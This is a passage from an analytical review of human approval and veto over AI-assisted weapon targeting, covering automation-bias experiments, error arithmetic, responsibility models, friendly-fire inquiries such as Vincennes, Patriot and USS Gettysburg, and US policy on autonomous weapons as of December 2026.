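### What explains the difference

Warnings explain little on their own. The robot told the students that it could make mistakes, and they still gave up more than half of their right answers. The Australian cadets also received a warning, and they hardly responded to the labels. Their warning may have worked better because they could confirm it, even without a score, by seeing the software mislabel an obvious object. The students never saw the robot make an identifiable error. The practice feedback in the aircraft task taught people about their own performance, not the algorithm's.

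Differences in how well people could check the target fit the order of the results better. People followed the advice most when the evidence had disappeared, less when they could compare an aircraft with a guide for a few seconds, and least when they could watch a person for 20 seconds. Comparisons within each experiment give weaker support. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched only about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and those rounds always came last, so tiredness or practice may have contributed.

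The camera clips suggest that whether people follow advice depends on how sure they feel, even if they are wrong. The cadets were very poor at recognising the camera, so they had much to gain from a correct label, but they remained confident even when their decisions were wrong. The students with the robot felt unsure, averaging about 55 out of 100 for confidence, and readily followed its advice. An operator who is confident in a wrong decision may therefore ignore a correct label that would have saved someone. Operators who doubt a correct decision may also abandon it when the label is wrong.

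These experiments cannot show what effect training has, because none of them randomly assigned people to receive it. The most direct comparison is between cadets and the public in the aircraft task, but those groups also differed in skill at the task. Military training did not prevent the Australian cadets from shooting most of the people who carried the camera.

The form of the advice may also matter. The robot waited for an answer, contradicted it and asked the student to answer again, which could suggest that the first answer was wrong. The cadet saw the labels while still deciding, and no objection followed the decision. The effect doesn't require a humanlike voice, since it also occurred with the text-box version of the robot, but that version still contradicted people after they had answered. A useful control would ask some participants to answer again without any advice.

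It is also unclear how much of this behaviour is specific to machines. In the aircraft task, the cadets switched about as often for a human analyst as for an algorithm. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for 62 US military cadets who had worked with a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their choice. The dilemma has no correct answer, so these changes aren't errors, but they suggest that part of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to a colleague. Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser, so their experiment can't separate automation bias from such deference.

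An experimenter could test the role of confidence directly with the misleading camera. Before showing the clips, the experimenter would tell half of the cadets that most people mistake one of the objects for a rifle, but not which one. These cadets would be less confident but no better at recognising the camera. All of the cadets would then see labels that were right 80 percent of the time. If correct labels prevented more shootings of people carrying the camera among the warned cadets than among the others, overconfidence would partly explain why the others ignored the labels. As with any warning, the experimenter would also need to count the armed people whom the cadets failed to shoot.

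## Measuring what human approval or veto adds

The experiments on AI advice measured how much a machine changes people's decisions. To judge approval or veto as a safeguard, an experimenter has to compare the engagements that go ahead under an operator with those the machine would have made alone. This means counting how many of the machine's wrong engagements the operator stops and how many correct ones the operator also stops.

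### Person alone, machine alone, and both

Suppose the software on the remote gun marks 5 percent of forbidden targets as hostile, and the gun fires only at marked targets that the operator approves. If the operator wrongly approves 20 percent of those marks, the gun attacks 0.05 × 0.20 = 1 percent of forbidden targets. If the operator starts deferring to the software and approves 60 percent of them, the gun attacks 3 percent, even though the software and the approval rule haven't changed.

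The table below extends this example, with invented numbers, to 200 enemies and 1,000 forbidden targets.

| | Enemies attacked | Forbidden targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 180 | 50 |
| Person alone | 170 | 200 |
| Both, with a careful operator | 162 | 10 |
| Both, with a deferential operator | 171 | 30 |

The careful operator blocks 40 of the machine's 50 wrong engagements and 18 of its 180 right ones. The deferential operator blocks 20 of the wrong engagements and 9 of the right ones.

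If an experiment compared only the person alone with the deferential operator, wrong attacks would fall from 200 to 30. The experimenters might credit that drop to human oversight, when the machine alone would already have cut the number to 50. An experiment without the person-alone condition couldn't show whether the software helps at all. The machine-alone condition is easy to add, because the experimenters can run the software on the recorded scenes without participants.

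Under this strict form of approval, the operator can only block attacks, so the operator and machine together can't attack more forbidden targets than the machine would alone. If the operator may also fire at targets the machine hasn't marked, the two can do worse than the machine alone.

### Errors that coincide

It is tempting to skip the joint condition, measure the operator's false engagement rate when working alone, and multiply it by the machine's. The correct formula is:

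P(forbidden target attacked) = P(machine marks it) × P(operator approves it, given that the machine has marked it)

The operator's solo error rate can replace the last term only if the operator's errors are independent of the machine's, meaning that the operator is no more likely to misjudge a target the machine has misjudged than any other target.

Deference breaks this assumption, but so do targets that are hard for both. Suppose a tenth of the forbidden targets are people with laundry poles and similar objects. The software marks 32 percent of these and 2 percent of the rest, which is 5 percent overall. An operator working alone fires at 65 percent of them and 15 percent of the rest, which is 20 percent overall. Even if the marks have no influence on the operator, the gun attacks

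0.1 × 0.32 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.15 = 2.35 percent

of forbidden targets, more than twice the 1 percent that independence would give. The operator approves 47 percent of the software's wrong marks simply because the software tends to be wrong about difficult targets.

If operators in the joint condition then approved 60 percent of wrong marks, deference would explain only 13 of the 40 percentage points between that rate and the solo rate of 20 percent. To separate deference from the difficulty of the targets, the experimenter should show the person-alone group the same targets that the software mislabelled, without the labels.

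Errors can also coincide less often than chance would predict. If the software relies on heat and the operator on an ordinary camera, each may catch what the other misses.

### Who could have prevented each error

*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) describes a "minimally-just" AI that blocks attacks on people and objects it recognises as protected, such as a person with raised hands or a tent with a red cross. It never chooses whom to attack. The first four columns below follow the paper's table of possible outcomes, and the last, added here, shows who could have prevented each error acting alone.

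| Truth | Operator's view | Machine's view | Result | Who could have prevented the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Protected | Protected | Spared | No error |
| Protected | Protected | Not protected | Spared by the operator | No error |
| Protected | Not protected | Protected | Spared by the machine | No error |
| Protected | Not protected | Not protected | Wrongly attacked | Either of them |
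| Not protected | Protected | Protected | Wrongly spared | Neither alone |
| Not protected | Protected | Not protected | Wrongly spared | The operator |
| Not protected | Not protected | Protected | Wrongly spared | The machine |
| Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Rightly attacked | No error |

When the machine and the operator can each stop an attack, a protected target is attacked only if both fail to recognise it, but a mistake by either is enough to spare an enemy. Suppose the machine fails to recognise 5 percent of protected targets, the operator fails to recognise 20 percent, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 protected targets, both would recognise 76, only the machine would recognise 19, only the operator would recognise 4, and one would be attacked. Devitt and colleagues acknowledge the military disadvantage when the machine wrongly calls off a strike, and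 they suggest new legal restrictions on enemies who deliberately cause such errors.

If the operator always looks at the target and acts in time, as assumed in the table, approval and veto give the same results. They differ when the operator is late or looking elsewhere, because the attack goes ahead only under veto. In the second row, an operator who recognises a protected target too late can't save it under veto. If the machine has correctly marked an enemy, the same delay loses the chance to attack under approval but does no harm under veto.

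The difference can be large. Suppose the careful operator from the earlier example gets to only 70 percent of the machine's marks in time.

| | Forbidden targets attacked | Enemies attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.7% | 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 57% |
| Veto | 0.05 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 2.2% | 0.90 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 84% |

If the operator's judgment and attention stay the same, veto triples the false engagement rate, but the gun also attacks 27 more of every hundred enemies. Real operators may look more or less often when they know that an attack will go ahead unless they stop it, so the effect of veto needs to be tested in an experiment.

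### Experiments that compare approval with veto

In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) asked 41 people to supervise four simulated drones that photographed soldiers along possible convoy routes. Each soldier or other target had to be marked on a map as friendly, enemy or neutral. Every participant worked under four arrangements, in varied order. Under "manual", participants classified every target themselves. Under "advice", they also saw the drone's suggestion. Under "consent", the drone selected a label that they had to confirm or change. Under "veto", the drone recorded its label and they could change it afterwards.

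| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correct | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload rating | 61 | 61 | 54 | 53 |
| Wrong convoy route chosen, out of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Participants were significantly more accurate and had a significantly lower workload under consent and veto than under the other two arrangements, but consent and veto did not differ significantly. Participants left the largest share of the drones' wrong labels uncorrected under veto, which is partly why Rebensky and colleagues recommend consent for identifying targets. The evidence on corrections is limited because each mission contained only two wrong labels, or 82 per arrangement across all participants.

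The study had no machine-alone condition, so its main result is hard to interpret. The drones missed two of 26 targets and mislabelled two of the 24 they found. If the accuracy figures count all 26, the drones alone would have scored 85 percent, and participants under consent added about one correct target per mission. If they count only the 24 found, the drones alone would have scored 92 percent, and the participants made the results worse.

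Nobody fired in this task, and the "veto" let participants correct the drone only after it had acted, which a gunner can't do with a shot. Lin's drone experiment came closer to a real veto, but its published scores combined wrongly authorised attacks with wrongly refused ones. No published experiment appears to have compared approval with veto while counting attacks on friendly and enemy targets separately.

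Such an experiment is feasible. To detect a rise in wrongful approvals from 20 to 30 percent at the usual significance level and power, each group must judge about 290 wrong marks. With the mix of targets in the first table, that means about 1,330 marks in all, before allowing for repeated decisions by the same person. Participants needn't see the unmarked targets, because they make no decision about them. The log should record whether the operator looked at each marked target before the deadline, so analysts can separate inattention from misjudgment.

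### The Responsibility Quantification model

Another approach is to calculate how much of the final decision comes from the person. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) do this with information theory, using an autonomous weapon as their example.

The model's inputs are the share of targets that are enemies, the sensitivity of the operator and of the machine, and the values assigned to right and wrong decisions for each. The machine labels each target, and the operator combines the label with what they see. An ideal operator uses a lower threshold for firing after a "hostile" label than after a "not hostile" one. The model uses these thresholds to calculate how often each combination of label and decision occurs.

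It then measures uncertainty with entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the probability of each possible outcome, and the formula adds up the terms for all of them. If an operator is equally likely to fire or hold fire, the entropy is 1 bit. If the chances are 90 and 10 percent, it is 0.47 bits, and if the decision is certain, it is 0. The operator's responsibility is

H(X|Y) / H(X)

where X is the operator's decision and Y is the machine's label. The top line is the uncertainty that remains about the decision once the label is known, and the bottom line is the uncertainty without the label.

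Suppose the software labels 50 of 100 targets hostile, and the operator fires at 45 of those and 5 of the other 50. The operator fires at half of all the targets, so H(X) is 1 bit. The chance of firing is 90 percent if the label is hostile and 10 percent if it isn't, so H(X|Y) is 0.47 bits. The operator's responsibility is H(X|Y)/H(X), or 47 percent. An operator who always followed the label would score 0 percent, and one whose decisions had no connection with it would score 100 percent.

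Douer and Meyer find that an ideal operator's responsibility falls below 20 percent once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator. They conclude that merely requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". Responsibility rises if the operator and the machine's designers weigh errors very differently, because the operator then has reason to overrule even a very accurate machine.

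The measure doesn't depend on whether the operator's interventions were right, which seriously limits its use in research on mistaken engagements. In the first table, the careful operator scores 26 percent and the deferential one 16 percent. The careful operator stops four-fifths of the wrong engagements, so a low score doesn't mean the check is useless. An operator who approved all 50 wrong engagements and only 122 of the 180 right ones would also score 26 percent, because they would approve the same number of engagements as the careful operator, so the score can't replace counts of wrong attacks stopped and right ones blocked.

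The weapon example also assumes that the operator and the machine observe uncorrelated features of the target, which is doubtful if both use the same camera. Because the example leaves out time, approval and veto can get identical scores.

### Measured and felt responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model on 60 students playing factory inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green square showed a classification system's verdict. The rectangles were easy to tell apart for half of the students (a sensitivity, d', of 2.3) and hard for the other half (d' of 1). Every student used both an accurate system (d' of 2.3) and a poor one (d' of 1).

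| Student's task | System | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except for students with the hard task and the accurate system, who overruled it far more than they should have. Students and system together reached a d' of 2.0, while the system alone had a d' of 2.3, so the students would have done better to follow it every time. A second experiment, with 30 students, repeated the hard task with the accurate system and measured responsibility at 43 percent.

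The students' average thresholds in the second experiment give a rough estimate of what they added. Out of 1,000 items, the system would raise 350 correct alarms and 75 false ones, and miss 50 defects. By this estimate, the students would have dismissed about 23 of the false alarms, but also about 23 of the correct ones. They would have caught about 15 of the missed defects, but wrongly rejected about 35 sound items that the system had passed. With their oversight, there would have been about 145 errors, compared with 125 for the system alone. Counting only the false alarms they dismissed, almost a third of the 75, would have made the students look useful.

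The students also rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. On the hard task, their average rating was 4.3 with the poor system and 2.5 with the accurate one. Across the six groups in the two experiments, average ratings were closely correlated with average measured responsibility (r = 0.94). This shows that the ratings rose and fell with the measured values. It doesn't establish Douer and Meyer's conclusion that people judged their contribution quite accurately, because students could have overestimated their share throughout. Their ratings also depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed.

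### Whether a statistical share is responsibility

One objection is that an operator's share of the variation in outcomes does not measure moral responsibility. Under approval, every attack requires the operator's consent, so the deferential operator who scores 16 percent could have prevented each of the 30 mistaken engagements. Chockler and Halpern's rival measure, which the 2018 paper discusses, is based on whether a person's choice made the difference in a particular case. By that measure, the operator would be fully responsible for each mistaken engagement.

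Douer and Meyer partly accept the objection. They say their model measures causal responsibility, which they distinguish from a person's assigned duties, legal liability and moral responsibility. But they warn that operators may face unjustified liability for outcomes to which they contributed little, and this warning makes sense only if an operator's causal contribution has some bearing on blame.

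*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examined a cheese factory's alert that a milk tank was empty and ready for cleaning. The alert was right 99.975 percent of the time. Obeying a false alert could flush detergent into a full tank, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels, but walking over to check the tank delayed production and cost 750 shekels. The best policy was always to obey the alert, so the operator's calculated responsibility was zero. Yet four of the five staff members questioned held an operator who had obeyed a false alert largely or fully responsible. The fifth, a control-room operator, did not.

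Douer and colleagues compare this to people's tendency to blame a person rather than the situation. But the shift supervisor had a good reason for blaming the operator. The supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and the operator could have called to ask about it. The calculation left out that option and included only two choices, cleaning the tank or walking over to it. By its own figures, an operator who suspected that a tank was full should have been willing to spend about 11 shekels on checking, which might well cover a call. Similarly, a remote gunner's calculated responsibility could be zero only because the analyst left out the option of zooming in.

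Douer and Meyer (2023) give the fullest reply to the objection in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. They agree that an average share can't be applied to a single event, and propose two other measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. The other scores how reasonable the decision was, given what the person knew.

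Their numerical example can be applied to the remote gun. One target in five is an enemy, and the software has labelled this one hostile. The label alone makes the probability of an enemy 72 percent. What the operator sees strongly suggests a harmless person and, taken alone, makes the probability 1 percent. Together they give 8 percent. If a right decision is worth 10 points, a wrong attack costs 10 and a missed enemy costs 20, the expected value of holding fire is

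0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 7.6

and that of attacking is −8.4. The operator holds fire, and the target turns out to be an enemy. The operator supplied 79 percent of the information by their measure, yet the decision gets the highest possible score for reasonableness.

This is much closer to how people ordinarily judge blame, since it excuses a sensible decision that turned out badly. Scores between the extremes are less meaningful because they depend on the units used for the payoffs. In another of the paper's examples, the slightly worse of two options scores 78 percent. If every payoff were multiplied by ten, it would score less than 10 percent, although the choice would be the same.

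The measure also takes the operator's information as given. If a gunner approves a plausible "hostile" label without looking at the screen, the label may be their only evidence, so approval can count as fully reasonable even though a glance at the window might have shown the laundry.

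## Comparing the experiments with real engagements

An experiment can show that a false briefing or a short deadline makes people attack more forbidden targets, but not whether the same thing happens in combat. Inquiries into real mistaken engagements offer a partial check, because they record whether the suspected causes were present. They also identify causes that experimenters have not tried to reproduce. Most well-documented cases involve air defence, where crews identify targets from symbols on a screen and usually have only minutes to decide.

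### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, a routine flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard, as *Reflections on the Shootdown of Flight 655* records. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis system, which tracks aircraft and controls missiles, had correct data on the airliner. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the plane was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded it was descending at the speed of a fighter. The captain, Will Rogers, judged it a threat and ordered the launch.

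The crew also got the transponder signal wrong. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, a secondary account, reports that the airliner transmitted a Mode III code throughout, the kind civil aircraft use, but people in the ship's control room reported a Mode II code that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

A crew that had accepted the machine's readings as displayed would probably have held fire, so this was not automation bias. It doesn't fit algorithm aversion well either, because the crew seem to have misread the data rather than distrusted it.

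The official inquiry was Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). As quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, it pointed to stress, fixation on the task and distortion of data, and reported that Rogers had 3 minutes and 40 seconds to decide. This fits the laboratory evidence on time pressure, and expectation probably contributed too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to rule out an attack. In signal detection terms, Rogers had a low threshold for firing because he treated the aircraft as hostile until shown otherwise. The crew's misreadings then made the airliner look more hostile.

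Another American ship, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and judged it non-hostile seconds before the launch. This is the closest any of these cases comes to having a control group. It shows that a crew could judge the aircraft correctly, but comparing only two ships can't show which difference between them led to the different judgments.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. The most useful account is *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for over 35 years and led the Army's effort to improve its crews' vigilance after the shootdowns. Patriot fires only with the operator's approval in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless the operator vetoes the engagement.

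In the first incident, the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and they did. This looks like automation bias, and Hawley names unwarranted trust in the system as a major contributor to both incidents. But Hawley also reports that the crews trusted the system without question because the Army had trained them to. When crews trained this way follow a wrong label, obedience to the Army may explain it as much as trust in the software.

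After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each attack, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker locked on to the F-18.

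Nobody was aiming at the F-18, so nobody had misjudged it. The director was wrong about what was on the screen and also about what the order would do, so the case barely fits the definition of a mistaken engagement. A participant who labels pictures and presses a "fire" button can't make the second mistake. An experiment could reproduce it only by letting participants change the weapon's mode and occasionally asking them what the weapon will do next.

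Hawley has argued against this use of the automatic mode since the 1980s and so is not a neutral witness. But Hawley described the dangers in a 1992 working paper, and that earlier warning is better evidence than an explanation found after the event.

### The Patriot calculation

Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in that war, two of them against friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of the attacks were wrong. Calculating a false engagement rate also requires the number of friendly aircraft that the batteries could have attacked. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported nine enemy missile attacks and 41,000 friendly sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft).

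Suppose the batteries had wrongly attacked 0.1 percent of those flights:

41,000 × 0.001 = 41

That would be 41 mistaken engagements and at most nine correct ones, so at least 82 percent of the attacks would have been wrong. Mistaken engagements would outnumber correct ones at any rate above 9/41,000, or about one flight in 4,600. The actual losses were one flight in 20,500, or 0.005 percent.

Sorties are a crude denominator because some flights probably never came within range of a battery, while others may have passed several. The error rate per decision is therefore unknown, but it was still far below any rate in the experiments. In the doorway experiment by Wilson and colleagues, students shot 1.2 percent of friends when enemies were rare. At that rate, the Patriot batteries would have attacked 492 friendly aircraft.

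Laboratory error rates are therefore useless as forecasts. The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to the field than its size, so a briefing that doubles errors in a simulator may not double them in real engagements. In the bell-curve model, raising a false engagement rate from 15 to 30 percent takes a threshold shift of about 0.51 standard deviations. The same shift would raise a rate of 0.005 percent to about 0.036 percent, a sevenfold increase, and the batteries would have attacked about 15 friendly aircraft instead of two. This estimate assumes that the curves keep their shape very far from the middle, which no experiment of ordinary size can check.

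Testing a crew directly against such a standard isn't practical either. To show with 95 percent confidence that its false engagement rate is below one in 4,600, the crew would have to make about 13,600 independent decisions about friendly aircraft without an error.

After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The batteries made no more mistaken engagements, but they also launched no more missiles. According to Hawley, a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get permission, and it was luck that no more of these missiles arrived.

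### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its crew had ejected, and the second missed the other by about 100 feet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

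The ship's screens showed the two jets as "unknown". The IFF ("identification friend or foe") equipment, which recognises friendly transponders, was malfunctioning. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had suffered repeated outages. A landing helicopter had forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage, and a radar plane overhead was also having problems. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF had failed. Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the control-room team mistook the two jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then attacking the carrier group.

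The formula for friend-recognition devices shows that a hidden fault can raise the share of unknown aircraft that are friendly. With ten friendly aircraft for every enemy, half of the unknowns are friendly if the device recognises 90 percent of friends. If it stops recognising any, the share rises to 91 percent, but the screen still labels them "unknown". In the closest laboratory result, wrong shots increased when Bryant and Smith's tracker showed out-of-date positions.

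Accounts of the investigation differ on how much the equipment contributed, but on balance the evidence that faulty equipment played a part is strong. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, group cohesion and "forceful backup" (crew members speaking up when a decision looks wrong). It does not mention equipment. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that no mechanical failure contributed, but also lists the IFF malfunction among the causes. TWZ quotes the investigation itself, which includes the faulty IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances that made firing the wrong decision. The Navy later spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis defects.

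The investigators still held the captain responsible, finding that the decision was wrong given all the information available. They also described the crew as poorly prepared to help. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and a joint exercise planned for ten days had lasted two. The crew had taken no part in planning that night's mission and was changing shifts as the jets came back.

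The Navy blacked out many of the investigation's conclusions. The published accounts don't show whether a person or the software first labelled the jets as missiles, or whether the software recommended firing. The case is therefore good evidence about unreliable identification but not about wrong AI advice.

### Two unexplained cases from 2026

On 2 March 2026, the third day of its war with Iran, the US lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the region, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean ground-based missiles or aircraft. Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspected a Kuwaiti fighter. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible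 For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that one jet fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering the airspace.

Kuwaiti forces had reason to expect an attack, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before. But nobody has published what the pilot saw or believed, or whether the F-15Es' transponders were on. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still lists the losses only as friendly fire, and no inquiry report appears to be public as of early December. If one pilot did fire all three missiles, the case provides much less evidence than three separate errors would, because one false belief may explain all three shots.

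Even less is known about the F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. In a preliminary assessment quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026), the US command attributed the pilot's ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that the command did not clarify whether anything had hit the F-16. The pilot may have ejected before a missile arrived, as the first Super Hornet's crew did. The investigation is continuing, and no source reports that automation contributed to either case.

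Early official statements can be wrong even when they are more detailed than these. After the Vincennes incident, Crowe first announced that the airliner had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted this with Fogarty's findings that it was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed. Anyone who classified the case from the first announcement would have concluded that the crew had read their screens correctly.

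### The school in Minab, 2026

The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, seems to have begun with an error in the target data, before any operator had a decision to make. Someone who receives the coordinates of a school wrongly listed as a military building can follow every instruction and still destroy the school. If that person believed the list, the strike was a mistaken engagement. Better eyesight or more time at the screen might not have prevented it, since a school can look much like a barracks from above.

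Out-of-date records mislead both analysts and software, so the data error doesn't show that Maven, the US military's system for combining intelligence and helping to select targets, picked the school. Later changes to Maven wouldn't show it either, because a military can improve software that was not at fault. To settle the question, an inquiry would have to publish which record the planners used, when anyone last checked it, who or what proposed the building as a target, and what the people who approved the strike could see.

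Experiments on AI advice would miss this kind of error because their participants can usually compare the advice with some evidence of their own. An experiment closer to Minab would give participants a target list with a few wrong entries. The picture would look equally likely to show something harmless or something military, and participants could discover the mistake only by requesting a newer record. The main measure would be how often they request one.

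### Which laboratory causes appear

| Suspected cause | Where it appears | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Priming | Vincennes: fear of an attack from the air. Gettysburg: belief that all friendly aircraft had landed | Witnesses described their expectations after learning what they had hit |
| Workload and time pressure | Vincennes: a gun battle and less than four minutes. Gettysburg: an attack under way and a change of shift | Other crews may have coped with similar pressure |
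| Unreliable identification | Patriot: a wrong label and a false track. Gettysburg: a failed IFF | The faults may have been common on days when nothing went wrong |
| Following wrong machine advice | Patriot: the Tornado | The Army had told crews to trust the system |

Unreliable identification has the best support as a cause of mistaken attacks in real engagements, because investigators can often confirm a fault from equipment records without relying on anyone's memory. Automation bias gets the most attention in debates about AI, but has clear support only from the Patriot engagements.

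### What the experiments leave out

In most of the experiments, the information on the screen is current, and a machine's error rate stays fixed for the session. On the USS Gettysburg, the equipment worked on some days and not on others, and the sailors on watch had not heard that it had failed. An experimenter could imitate this by switching off friend recognition partway through a mission without announcing it, then record how long participants take to notice. Only some participants should have a status light that shows the fault.

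Several things also went wrong at once. Testing every combination of four faults, such as a failed IFF, a lost data link, reduced radar coverage and a change of shift, would take 16 conditions. A smaller design would have six: no faults, each fault alone, and all four together. If the four together caused many more errors than their separate effects would predict, experiments that vary one fault at a time would underestimate the danger.

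Participants in experiments typically work alone, but the real engagements depended on messages between units. A Patriot battalion gave an order, and its batteries' equipment turned that order into an attack. In the Red Sea, the Gettysburg fired its second missile about a minute after the first. According to Marine Corps Times, a voice on the radio called out, "Stop shooting at us", yet the watch captain responsible gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Experiments usually move on to the next target after a wrong shot. A more realistic experiment would let the mission continue, have the "friendly" unit complain over a crowded radio channel, and measure how long the crew takes to stop firing.

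Organisational pressure is harder to reproduce in a laboratory. Hawley describes short training built on rote drills, and crews who change jobs before they become proficient. The general who commanded the Army's air-defence centre described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Researchers cannot randomly assign soldiers to five years of poor training, but they can randomly choose who hears a senior officer declare that the system is always right, and can compare crews that have trained together for ten days with crews that have trained together for two.

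### Hindsight and missing successes

Once investigators know that the target was friendly, the clues that pointed to a friend look more obvious than they did at the time. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director because it judged that there was enough evidence to stop the attack after the launch. Hawley considers this a plain case of hindsight bias. The Gettysburg investigators judged the captain by all the information available, some of which may not have reached him, but they also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it.

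The severity of the punishment after an inquiry is a poor measure of the size of the error. The Gettysburg's captain lost his command after a shootdown that killed nobody. The Navy disciplined no one after the Vincennes killed 290 people, even though the ship's own system had the correct data, and the memorandum approving Fogarty's findings included an order to withdraw an administrative censure.

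A fairer test would replay the recorded screens and radio calls to other trained crews who don't know how the event ended. The recording should be mixed with many others, most from engagements that went well, since a crew shown only one scene will guess that something went wrong. If half the crews also fire, the original decision was ordinary for people with that equipment and training, even if it broke the rules.

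Even perfect case files would cover only the failures. According to TWZ, the Navy found the IFF defect well beyond the Gettysburg, and more than 30 of its surface ships had taken part in the fighting. Many crews may have worked with the same fault and held their fire, in which case the fault alone seldom causes a shootdown. There may also have been other near misses. If the Gettysburg had fired only its second missile, outsiders would probably never have heard of it, and Hawley mentions only anecdotal reports of Patriot's close calls in the 1991 Gulf War.

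To estimate how much a fault raises the risk, a navy would have to record, for every friendly aircraft that its screens showed as "unknown", whether the IFF was working and whether the crew prepared to fire, fired or held back. It could then compare how often crews prepared to fire, and how often they fired, with and without the fault. Preparing to fire is worth recording separately because it happens more often than firing. The crew of the Gettysburg targeted three friendly jets, fired at two and destroyed one, so a list of lost aircraft would include only one of the three.

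## Judging human oversight of lethal decisions

Experiments can show how many mistaken attacks an operator stops, but they can't settle whether a machine should be allowed to kill someone without human approval, because people can object to that even if the machine never makes a mistake. Most arguments about human oversight rely on both empirical and moral claims, and the current rules are vague enough that several sides can cite them in support.

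### The rules in December 2026

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It also calls for realistic tests, controls that trained operators readily understand, and clear feedback on what the system is doing. Senior officials must generally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode, so the remote gun avoids this review only if nobody can set it to fire by itself.

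The deadline for revising the directive passed on 3 September, apparently without a new text. If the department changes the directive, the defence authorisation act for 2024 requires it to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days. The act for 2025 also requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves or deploys. Neither requirement gives Congress a veto. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, a bill introduced in March 2026, would bar the department from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation.

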